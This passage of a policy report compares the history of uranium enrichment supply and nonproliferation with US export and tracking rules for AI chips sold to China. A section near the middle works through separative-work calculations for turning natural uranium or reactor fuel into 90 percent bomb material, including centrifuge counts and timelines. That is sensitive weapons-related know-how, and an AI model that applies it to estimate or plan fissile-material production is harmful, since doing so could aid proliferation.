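The United States could have opposed Urenco. Britain had promised not to pass on American nuclear secrets, and American scientists inspected the British designs to see whether they contained any. According to one reviewer in Nuti and colleagues, the scientists judged the machines primitive and no commercial threat, so Washington cleared them despite considerable evidence of American influence. Opposing Urenco might also have lost the United States West Germany's support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Documents republished by Bunk show that American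 officials moderately favoured the project by 1969.

France meanwhile organised Eurodif, which built a large diffusion plant at Tricastin with money from Italy, Belgium, Spain and, from 1975, Iran. France had also broken the American monopoly by ordering enrichment from the Soviet Union. The United States only then offered to share its diffusion technology for a multinational plant in Europe. European governments were sceptical, and the plan was never carried out.

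### The year supply became doubtful

In the early 1970s, utilities around the world were ordering reactors faster than the Atomic Energy Commission could promise to fuel them. In July 1974 the commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts, and it soon made some existing foreign contracts conditional. Customers who had agreed to depend on American fuel learned that the United States might not have enough for them.

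Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* blames the decision to close the order books for the loss of the American lead in enrichment, saying that European customers responded by building centrifuge plants. The dates don't quite fit, because Urenco existed three years before the books closed and Eurodif became a company in 1973. But closing the books gave both companies customers and undermined the argument against building more plants, which had always been that American uranium was cheap and plentiful.

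Brazil reacted most strongly. Washington would no longer guarantee fuel for the country's first power reactor, which an American company was building, so in June 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had refused to sell that combination, and it pressed West Germany to cancel the deal but failed.

India had exploded a nuclear device two months before the order books closed. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but under a 1963 agreement the United States would supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years.

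Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. A buyer without nuclear weapons now had to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, and the rule applied to existing contracts after a two-year grace period. India refused. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator rejected two fuel shipments for Tarapur, but President Carter overruled it, and the Senate upheld his decision by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the United States and India agreed that France would take over supplying the fuel. France eventually adopted the same inspection rule and stopped its supply, after which China and then Russia supplied Tarapur.

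The reactors kept running throughout, so the market worked in the narrow sense that it kept them fuelled. But each change of supplier required a government willing to sell under looser conditions than the last one. Other buyers could also see that a change in American law had interrupted a 30-year contract, though Washington could fairly reply that India had exploded a bomb made with assistance meant for peaceful use.

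### From restraint to criteria

The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. In guidelines published in 1978, this Nuclear Suppliers Group asked members to exercise "restraint" in selling sensitive technology such as enrichment. If a member did sell an enrichment plant, the buyer would need the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 percent. The guidelines were voluntary and did not ban such sales, but members sold very little enrichment technology to new countries afterwards.

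Besides imposing restrictions, the 1978 American law directed the president to seek an international fuel authority with its own stockpile, open to countries that accepted full inspection and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own. Nobody created the authority. Many governments remembered the inspection rule and the fight over Tarapur much better than this offer. Some also suspected that a large international study of the fuel cycle, started by Carter in 1977, was meant to talk them out of enrichment.

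In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have full-scale, working plants. In return, countries that renounced both would have reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price. Bush made the proposal after investigators exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working for a Urenco contractor in the Netherlands. Khan used the designs for Pakistan's bomb and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

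The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, shared Bush's worry. He warned in 2005, in remarks quoted by the Century Foundation, that the system could not last if "scores more States" acquired the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. Bush's remedy was less popular because it would have permanently divided countries according to the facilities they had in 2004. Canada, a major uranium producer that had no enrichment plant but might have wanted one, was among the objectors.

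The Suppliers Group took seven years to agree on an alternative. Its 2011 criteria allow enrichment exports to countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with their inspection agreements and accept the IAEA's more intrusive inspections under the Additional Protocol. A regional inspection arrangement can substitute for the protocol, which accommodated Brazil and Argentina. Suppliers should also deliver the equipment as a "black box", so that the buyer can operate the centrifuges without learning how to copy them. A buyer that met the criteria would still depend on the supplier for repairs and replacements.

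### Buyers that went without

The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment most clearly. Its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States legally bound it not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It had announced this policy in 2008 to win support for a nuclear programme in a region where any such programme arouses suspicion. It planned only four reactors, too few to justify the cost of an enrichment plant. In 2012 it signed contracts with six companies, including ones from France, Russia and the United States, to supply fuel for the reactors' first 15 years.

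The Emirates can also ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country more favourable terms, and they may soon have reason to. According to Ellen Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* (2026), the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement on 22 July 2026 that could allow enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year joint study. The next day, President Trump said the agreement would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel.

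South Korea has gone without enrichment for much longer and more reluctantly. In the 1970s its military government had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and the United States pressured it into dropping a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. In 1992 it agreed with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. The South largely kept to this agreement even though the North broke it, but South Korean scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in a laboratory in 2000. South Korea became one of the world's largest producers of nuclear power and an exporter of reactors while buying its enrichment abroad.

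The United States has some legal control over South Korea's nuclear programme through the two countries' cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of American law. American companies need such an agreement to export reactors or fuel, and it gives Washington a say over what the buyer does with the material. In negotiating the current agreement, signed in 2015, Seoul asked for advance consent to enrich and reprocess but did not get it.

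That changed, at least on paper, after Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. Their joint fact sheet, published in November, said that the United States supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, but it did not give Seoul permission to enrich. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By July, progress on enrichment and reprocessing was much slower than expected (유, 2026, *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*). In September, the two governments were still discussing revisions to the 123 agreement (The Korea Times, 2026, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*).

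The Saudi agreement made the delay harder for South Korea to accept. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), an editorial published four days after the signing, complained that Washington was willing to consider enrichment for Saudi Arabia while still restricting an ally. A country may tolerate a restriction for decades but find it humiliating once another buyer seems about to escape it.

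The United States is also trying to become a better supplier. It closed its last gaseous diffusion plant in 2013, and by the early 2020s American utilities were getting about a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia. An American official said in Seoul in October 2026 that the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

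### Buyers that insisted on their own

Japan built its own enrichment plants without a serious fight with Washington. It made the centrifuge a national project in the early 1970s and opened a commercial plant at Rokkasho in 1992. The plant has never come close to supplying all of Japan's reactors, and Japan still buys most of its enrichment abroad, but officials valued the plant as insurance for a country with almost no fuel of its own. Washington accepted the plant more easily partly because Japan was an ally under full inspection.

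Under their 1975 deal, West Germany supplied Brazil with an enrichment method that forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, but it proved uneconomic. From the late 1970s the Brazilian navy secretly developed centrifuges outside international inspection, and in 1987 the government announced that it had mastered enrichment. After returning to civilian rule, Brazil set up joint inspections with Argentina, and in 1998 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2006 it opened an enrichment plant at Resende that supplies part of the fuel for its two reactors. Brazil had developed its centrifuges itself during two decades of refusals by suppliers, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of them inspectors could see. It has never accepted the Additional Protocol.

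Iran has the best-documented grievance about fuel supply, although its case that supply was its only concern is the least convincing. Under the Shah, it lent France $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10 percent share, expecting enriched uranium in return. Iran cancelled much of its nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution, and when it later asked for the uranium, France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received any fuel. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted.

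The fuel arrangement at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power plant, almost fully addressed that complaint. German builders abandoned the plant after the revolution, and Russia took over in 1995. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use, along with the plutonium it contains. When the first deliveries arrived in late 2007, President Bush said that Russian fuel meant Iran had no need to learn to enrich. The reactor joined the grid in 2011.

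Iran continued to enrich anyway. It had bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987 and built a plant at Natanz, which it acknowledged only after an opposition group exposed it in 2002. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level that Bushehr cannot use. Iran was at least keeping open the option of a bomb, since fear of losing its fuel supply does not explain that stockpile.

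In 2009, a fuel deal with Iran failed because of mistrust, although both sides said they wanted it. A research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes was running out of fuel, which was enriched to just under 20 percent. The United States, Russia and France proposed that Iran send out most of its low-enriched uranium and receive finished fuel about a year later. Iran wanted a simultaneous exchange on its own territory. Neither side would deliver first, and after the talks failed, Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself in February 2010.

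### Can a fuel bank make supply believable?

Guarantees of fuel supply are meant to remove a country's legitimate reason for enriching its own uranium. Buyers already have some protection because they can stockpile fuel and sign contracts with several companies. In advice to the head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, LaMontagne (2005) recommended adding a commercial consortium of suppliers and a strategic uranium reserve.

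The most ambitious scheme is the IAEA's fuel bank. It began in 2006, when the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million through a private foundation on the condition that governments contribute twice as much. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010 with no votes against, although Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abstained. It opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium two years later. It holds 90 tonnes, enough for about one full load of a large reactor.

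A country can buy from the bank if political or other exceptional events have cut off its supply and it is complying with its inspection agreement. It does not have to give up enrichment. That requirement was central to Bush's proposal, but the bank's founders dropped it because many developing countries would have rejected a bank that imposed it, and the founders wanted a supply that buyers would consider neutral.

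No country is known to have used the bank, perhaps because the commercial market is reliable, or perhaps because the bank solves the wrong problem. A single load keeps a reactor running for a few years at most. A manufacturer also has to turn the bank's enriched uranium into fuel assemblies designed for the particular reactor. If only one company makes those assemblies and its government forbids the sale, the uranium is of little use. Most importantly, a fuel bank is no use to a government that wants enrichment for prestige or as a step towards weapons.

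### Did withholding work?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, challenges the whole policy. He argues that nearly any country can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. He drew on the history of about 20 national programmes, formerly secret American and British studies, and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology was once a real barrier but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He found that more than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently and that existing controls would not have stopped them.

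Kemp allows that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their governments could not manage a research programme. Most of the countries that succeeded, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He thinks they held back because they faced no pressing threat and valued their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation. In his view, governments should worry less about machines and more about why a country might want weapons.

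Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agreed. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he reads Kemp as calling for less emphasis on restricting supply and more on influencing governments' motives. He doubts that one article will settle an argument that has divided American specialists since 1945.

The countries that caused the most alarm fit Kemp's argument poorly, though. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea all benefited from designs from the Netherlands, as Kemp wrote with Wood and Glaser in 2008. They might have managed without Khan, but they evidently thought his help was worth paying for. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that countries that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire weapons. Other scholars, including Jacques Hymans, put more weight on how competently a government runs its programme.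 A reviewer in Nuti and colleagues faulted Krige for not engaging with this debate.

A more modest defence of withholding enrichment technology is that it delays the technology's spread. SIPRI concludes that secrecy under Atoms for Peace slowed the spread of enrichment plants for a time, but did not stop it or keep France or China from building hydrogen bombs. The value of such a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. By the time Brazil and South Korea could have built a bomb, both had different governments with different ambitions. A few years' delay does less good against a government whose aims stay the same.

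The two sides are also partly talking about different amounts of enrichment. Kemp's argument concerns the few thousand SWU a year that a small weapons programme needs. A simple centrifuge produces roughly one SWU a year, so about 5,000 of them could make enough material for one bomb a year. Fuelling one large reactor would take more than 100,000. Withholding the technology has therefore done little to stop a determined government from making a bomb. It has done much more to keep buyers of reactor fuel dependent on a few large suppliers, because those buyers need far more enrichment and have to consider its cost.

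### When countries accepted fuel without enrichment

Price mattered most to governments that only wanted electricity. France's partners gave up the joint enrichment plant in 1957 because American uranium was much cheaper, and the Emirates would have had only four reactors over which to spread the cost of a plant. The price argument for buying fuel weakens as a country's reactor fleet grows, which is one reason South Korea is again asking for permission to enrich uranium.

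Having several suppliers also reassured buyers. The Emirates' six contracts made it unlikely that any one government could shut down its reactors. When a single supplier dominated the market, as the United States did until the early 1970s, buyers looked for alternatives even before it proved unreliable. But having several suppliers also makes fuel less useful as leverage, because a buyer can more easily ignore threats from any one of them.

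Countries accepted going without enrichment for longer when the terms seemed fair and did not require them to give up their rights permanently. Many have gone decades without enriching uranium, but very few have promised never to do so. Among America's partners, only the Emirates and Taiwan have made that promise legally binding in their nuclear agreements. The Emirates' agreement includes a clause against giving their neighbours better terms.

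Most of the buyers that accepted American fuel without enrichment were friendly with the United States, and some relied on it for their defence. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer in Nuti and colleagues' roundtable, points out that Krige's cases are all industrialised allies and doubts that the approach would work on adversaries. The Soviet Union likewise supplied its allies with reactors and nuclear materials while keeping enrichment to itself. It made one exception, for China, which it helped to build a gaseous diffusion plant. Moscow ended its nuclear assistance in 1959, when the two governments fell out. China finished the plant without Soviet help and used uranium enriched there in its first atomic bomb, in 1964.

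## Where the comparison with reactor fuel holds and where it fails

A country can use reactor fuel or AI chips without being able to make them, and in both trades a few suppliers have tried to sell the product while withholding the machinery to make it. But an AI chip lasts much longer than a load of fuel and is useful as soon as it arrives. China also starts from a stronger position than most countries that bought fuel.

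### The case against nuclear models

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that such comparisons mislead. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms its owner's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. No ingredient of AI is as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken many to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article argues instead for models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that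 most countries already have.

The best reply is that the partial bargain borrows from nuclear policy only the practice of selling a product while withholding the means of producing it. That practice could work for any product that is much harder to make than to use. The bargain's supporters don't have to believe that AI resembles a bomb or that the world needs a new inspection agency.

The objection about ingredients is weak against that narrower comparison. AI Frontiers says nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but more than a dozen countries mine uranium. Suppliers withheld enrichment technology, and Kemp thinks nearly any country can now build basic centrifuges, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines. At least for now, the means of production are therefore harder to obtain for chips than for bomb material. AI Frontiers expects the present suppliers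 to lose their dominance but accepts that export controls can gain time. The more modest defence of withholding enrichment technology is also that it gains time.

The objection about gradual value is harder to answer because chips have no equivalent of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

Engineers calculate enrichment work with a value function:

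V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. The function measures how well separated the two isotopes are. It equals zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The work in SWU is the product's mass in kilograms times the function's value for the product, plus the same quantity for the waste, minus the same quantity for the starting material.

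Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, and leaves waste at 0.3 percent. To make one kilogram at 4 percent, it needs 9.002 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 8.002 kilograms of waste. The values are 2.924 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the natural uranium. The work is therefore:

(1 × 2.924) + (8.002 × 5.771) − (9.002 × 4.869) ≈ 5.3 SWU

The same method gives the work for bomb material, starting either from natural uranium or from reactor fuel:

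| Product | Starting material | Amount needed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg at 4% | Natural uranium | 9 kg | 5.3 SWU |
| 1 kg at 90% | Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| 1 kg at 90% | Uranium at 4% | 24 kg | 65 SWU |

Producing those 24 kilograms of 4 percent uranium takes about 128 SWU, or two-thirds of the 193. A country that buys reactor fuel has therefore bought most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material. With 5,000 simple centrifuges, it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, but only four or five months from reactor fuel, once it had turned the fuel pellets back into gas. One bomb would use about 680 kilograms of fuel, a small part of the 20 tonnes that a large reactor needs each year.

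A country without centrifuges could not turn any amount of reactor fuel into a bomb. Suppliers can therefore sell a customer as much fuel as its reactors need, provided they keep it from getting centrifuges and check that the fuel stays in the reactors.

An accelerator needs no further processing. Once a company has installed H200s in servers and connected them, it can start training a model if it has electricity, data and engineers, all of which China has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power and train frontier models in the short term.

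Quantity also matters more for chips than for reactor fuel. A developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, although it pays for more electricity and loses some speed in the links between them. Washington can limit the performance or number of chips sold, but it can't choose a grade that is good for online shopping and useless for military planning. As AI Frontiers points out, AI is not itself a weapon, and most of the chips would probably do ordinary commercial work. But the seller can't know in advance which ones will be used for something else.

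High-bandwidth memory sold separately is more like reactor fuel, because the foreign supplier has done much of the difficult work but the buyer still has to build the accelerator.

### Fuel runs out and chips fall behind

Most reactors need some new fuel every year or two, and they shut down if deliveries stop and the stockpile runs out. An AI chip can run for years with only some spare parts and software updates from Nvidia. A chip embargo would therefore mostly prevent the buyer from adding computing capacity, whereas a fuel embargo would eventually take away electricity it already has.

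Chips do fall behind newer ones, though. Suppose China had 900,000 H200s and received no more, while American computing power doubled every year (a rate chosen for illustration). After three years, China's H200s would provide an eighth as much computing power relative to America's total as they did at the start. They would still do as many calculations as before, and better algorithms might let developers do more with them. An embargo would therefore hurt a government trying to match the best American models much more than one that wants to keep running a surveillance system it has already built.

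This makes export thresholds for chips hard to keep. The difference between reactor fuel and bomb uranium is physical and has not changed since 1955, whereas American officials have had to redraw the line for chips every few years. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a bill now before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. By the time the ban expired, Blackwell might be the older chip that officials were willing to sell.

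Chipmaking tools are also more worth withholding than centrifuges because chip technology keeps advancing. A bomb needs no better uranium today than it did in 1945, so a government with old centrifuges has all the enrichment technology it needs. But a Chinese fab stuck at 7nm would fall further behind each time TSMC introduced a new process. Delay can therefore do lasting damage to a chipmaker's competitive position, even if the machine eventually arrives.

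### One seller's permission

Utilities can buy enrichment from companies in Russia, Western Europe and China, so a government that loses one supplier can usually find another, as India did for Tarapur. China has no comparable choice of foreign accelerators. TSMC makes the chips of both Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, and the United States claims authority over what TSMC and the three large memory makers sell to China. Washington can therefore cut off legal supply more completely than any single enrichment supplier can today, which puts it closer to the position it held in nuclear fuel before the early 1970s.

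Most countries that bought reactor fuel had no enrichment plant and no bomb, and most had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build a bomb. Supplying them with fuel was partly a way to keep them from changing their minds. China already trains frontier AI models, and its main alternative to imported chips is domestic production by firms such as SMIC, which already makes 7nm chips. Accelerator sales can't stop China from becoming an AI power, but they could affect how far it stays behind the United States and how many advanced chips it makes for itself. Those goals are less definite than preventing a first bomb, and it is harder to check whether they have been met.

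China has also made no promise about AI like the one non-nuclear countries made under the treaty, and it is a rival of the United States, while most of the countries that bought American fuel were friendly. The closest earlier case is France in the late 1950s, which was able and determined to build its own plant, but even France was an ally.

### Where the chips are

IAEA inspectors check a country's declarations about its nuclear material by examining records, measuring samples, and putting seals and cameras on equipment. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls these inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Reactor fuel is fairly easy to track because it comes in large assemblies, goes to a few known sites, and is dangerously radioactive after use.

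Accelerators are small and pass through many hands. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that someone can divert it at each sale. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise warns that such estimates are very uncertain because researchers see only detected smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

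Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five ways of checking where chips are and judged that only physical inspections and ping-based verification were accurate and secure enough. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method also needs a secure way to prove which chip replied. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

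The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding the act to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Faisal writes that this was the last approval the three measures needed to be included. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

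The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose pings, audits at the buyer's site or several other methods. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls only for "periodic" audits. If a company knows when the auditors are coming, it can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice.

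The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, said the tracking requirements might not be feasible. Representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, nevertheless told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power) to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

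Some buyers seem willing to accept tracking in return for supply. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at a company that sells AI servers in Malaysia said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. Buyers of reactor fuel make a similar exchange on a larger scale when they accept inspection. But this company wants to show that its chips are not in China, while under the partial bargain many chips would be there legally.

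The American government would then need to know which building a chip was in and who was using it. CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The chip could therefore be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square miles, which could easily contain both an internet company's data centre and a military laboratory. Even that accuracy would require the trusted servers to be fairly close to the chips, and therefore inside China. Physical inspections could find the right building, but only if Beijing allowed them.

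### What the chips are doing

A chip can stay where its buyer said it would be and still do work the seller wanted to prevent. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces in an enrichment plant and find particles that show how far its owner has enriched uranium, but the main record of what a chip has done is in computer logs that the data centre's owner controls. The calculations used to train a military model also look much like those used to train a commercial one.

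Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so data centres could still reveal large projects by reporting who rents their chips, how many each customer uses and for how long. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips to them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. It can enforce this because neoclouds want more chips than it can supply. A Chinese cloud company might be just as eager for chips, but Beijing could forbid it to share the information, and Nvidia would struggle to tell whether a list was complete.

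Inspectors with access to the data centre could compare the reports with electricity use and network traffic. They would be more likely to find a huge undeclared training run than a few hundred chips running a finished model for the army. The partial bargain could therefore support a limit on the largest training runs more easily than a ban on military use.

### Taking chips back

Nvidia could lease AI chips to Chinese companies and collect them after a few years, much as Russia takes back used fuel from Iran's Bushehr plant, but the lease would be hard to enforce. A reactor operator that refuses to return its old fuel risks losing the next delivery, without which the reactor will stop. A Chinese company that refused to return its chips might also lose its next delivery, but the old chips would keep working, and Nvidia would have to go to a Chinese court to recover them.

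A buyer that returned the chips would also keep whatever it had made with them. When a reactor's owner returns spent fuel, the plutonium goes with it, but a trained model is a set of files that the buyer can copy before the chips leave and run on other hardware.

A seller could also build chips that stop working unless it regularly renews their permission to run. The buyer would then depend on the seller almost as a reactor operator depends on a fuel supplier. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a "kill switch" or a mechanism that limits where a chip can run. The clause would stop the government from using this law to demand such chips, though a company could still offer them. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches, and a buyer would have good reason to fear that the seller,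 or a hacker, might use one during a crisis.

Rented computing is the closest equivalent to reactor fuel. The customer pays by the hour and, when the rental ends, keeps only the models it has already trained. The data centre's operator can monitor how many chips a customer uses and cut off its access. To imitate nuclear practice as closely as possible, the United States would rent China computing power in friendly countries instead of shipping it H200s. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes large rentals harder, and the AI Overwatch Act would also restrict them, even though rentals are the kind of supply that Washington could most easily stop.

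### A promise to keep selling

The IAEA's fuel bank works partly because its uranium will still be usable decades from now. A bank of AI chips would need constant replacement, because most frontier developers would want newer ones within a few years. Stocking it with 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, about 20 times the $150 million that Buffett's pledge and the required government contributions would provide for the fuel bank.

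It would also be hard to find a neutral host for the bank, or a second supplier that did not need American permission. The United States would have to promise not to withhold that permission except in circumstances both governments had agreed on in advance.

Such a promise might guarantee China a set amount of computing power each year, with newer chips replacing older ones on a fixed schedule. Washington could suspend deliveries for a violation, such as moving chips to a military site, but not over an unrelated trade dispute. An outside panel could examine the evidence, and China could receive several months' notice before a suspension. The agreement would also have to cover software updates and spare parts, since withholding them would gradually make the delivered chips less useful.

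American companies and politicians want more freedom to change the rules than this would allow. In its November announcement, Nvidia supported congressional limits on the types and numbers of chips sold to countries such as China, and said those limits should change as technology advances. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for advanced chips that the act did not ban. Even if a president made China a firm offer, Congress could stop the deliveries, much as the 1978 nuclear law changed the terms of India's fuel contract.

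The United States could make its promise more believable by delivering chips early. China could keep a reserve of new accelerators on its own territory, as a utility keeps spare fuel, and replace them as better models appeared. But a reserve large enough to reassure Beijing would also let it ignore an American threat to stop deliveries for a while. Nuclear suppliers can accept that because their main aim is to keep the buyer from enriching uranium. Washington would have to decide whether it cared more about keeping China from making its own chips or about being able to cut off its supply.

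## Whether sold chips replace Chinese chips or add to them

Supporters of the partial bargain expect chip sales to slow Chinese chipmaking by taking customers away from Huawei and its Chinese rivals. In late 2026, however, those companies sell nearly every AI chip they can get made, so most of the accelerators that American companies sold to China would add to its computing power rather than replace Chinese chips. Sales might still hold Chinese chipmakers back over several years by lowering their profits and keeping developers on Nvidia's software.

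### What a sale adds

If the United States sells China S chips and a fraction d of them replace Chinese chips, China's stock grows by S(1 − d). The fraction d is the displacement rate. Counting chips this way works only if the American and Chinese chips are equally good. Suppose an H200 does the work of two Huawei accelerators, and each H200 sold replaces one Huawei chip. The displacement rate by chip count is 1, which implies that China gained nothing, even though each replacement is twice as fast. Measured in computing power, the rate is 0.5. From here on, this report measures displacement in computing power.

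The rate d depends mostly on how far demand exceeds what Chinese chipmakers can produce. Suppose they can make 100 chips a year, and another 40 that are no better are imported. If Chinese companies want 160 chips, the chipmakers still sell all 100, so d is zero. If companies want 120, the first 20 imports fill orders that Chinese chipmakers couldn't, and the other 20 displace domestic chips, so d is 0.5. If companies want only 100, every import can displace a domestic chip, so d can be as high as 1.

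A company that gets H200s may well cancel its order with Huawei. But as long as Huawei has a queue of buyers, the next company in it takes those Huawei chips.

### Sold out

数独社's *寒武纪，把家底押给2027* (2026), an article about the Beijing chip designer Cambricon, cites an industry estimate that SMIC's 7nm-class process can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026. Chinese companies want about 4.2 million. Huawei has about 43 percent of SMIC's capacity for these chips, and Cambricon has 11 percent.

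The article doesn't identify who made the estimate, but other reports also describe a shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had no more of that accelerator to sell. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said that by late November SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The waiting times are better evidence of a shortage than the 98 percent figure, because SMIC makes many kinds of chips and could be that busy without its 7nm lines being full.

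Prices have risen too. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. Both companies were paying much more for memory, so strong demand wasn't the only cause. But a company with many unsold chips would have had trouble passing those costs on to buyers.

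Cambricon had an inventory worth 11.7 billion yuan at the end of September, but very little of it seems to be unsold accelerators. At the end of June, when the inventory was 8.2 billion yuan, 93 percent was raw materials and chips still in production, and only 85 million yuan was finished goods. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets the inventory, along with 3 billion yuan in advance payments to suppliers, as an effort to secure future production. Cambricon is taking a risk, because its customers have not paid for most of the sales it is stocking up for. Their advance payments fell to 141 million yuan.

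### Nvidia's shrinking share

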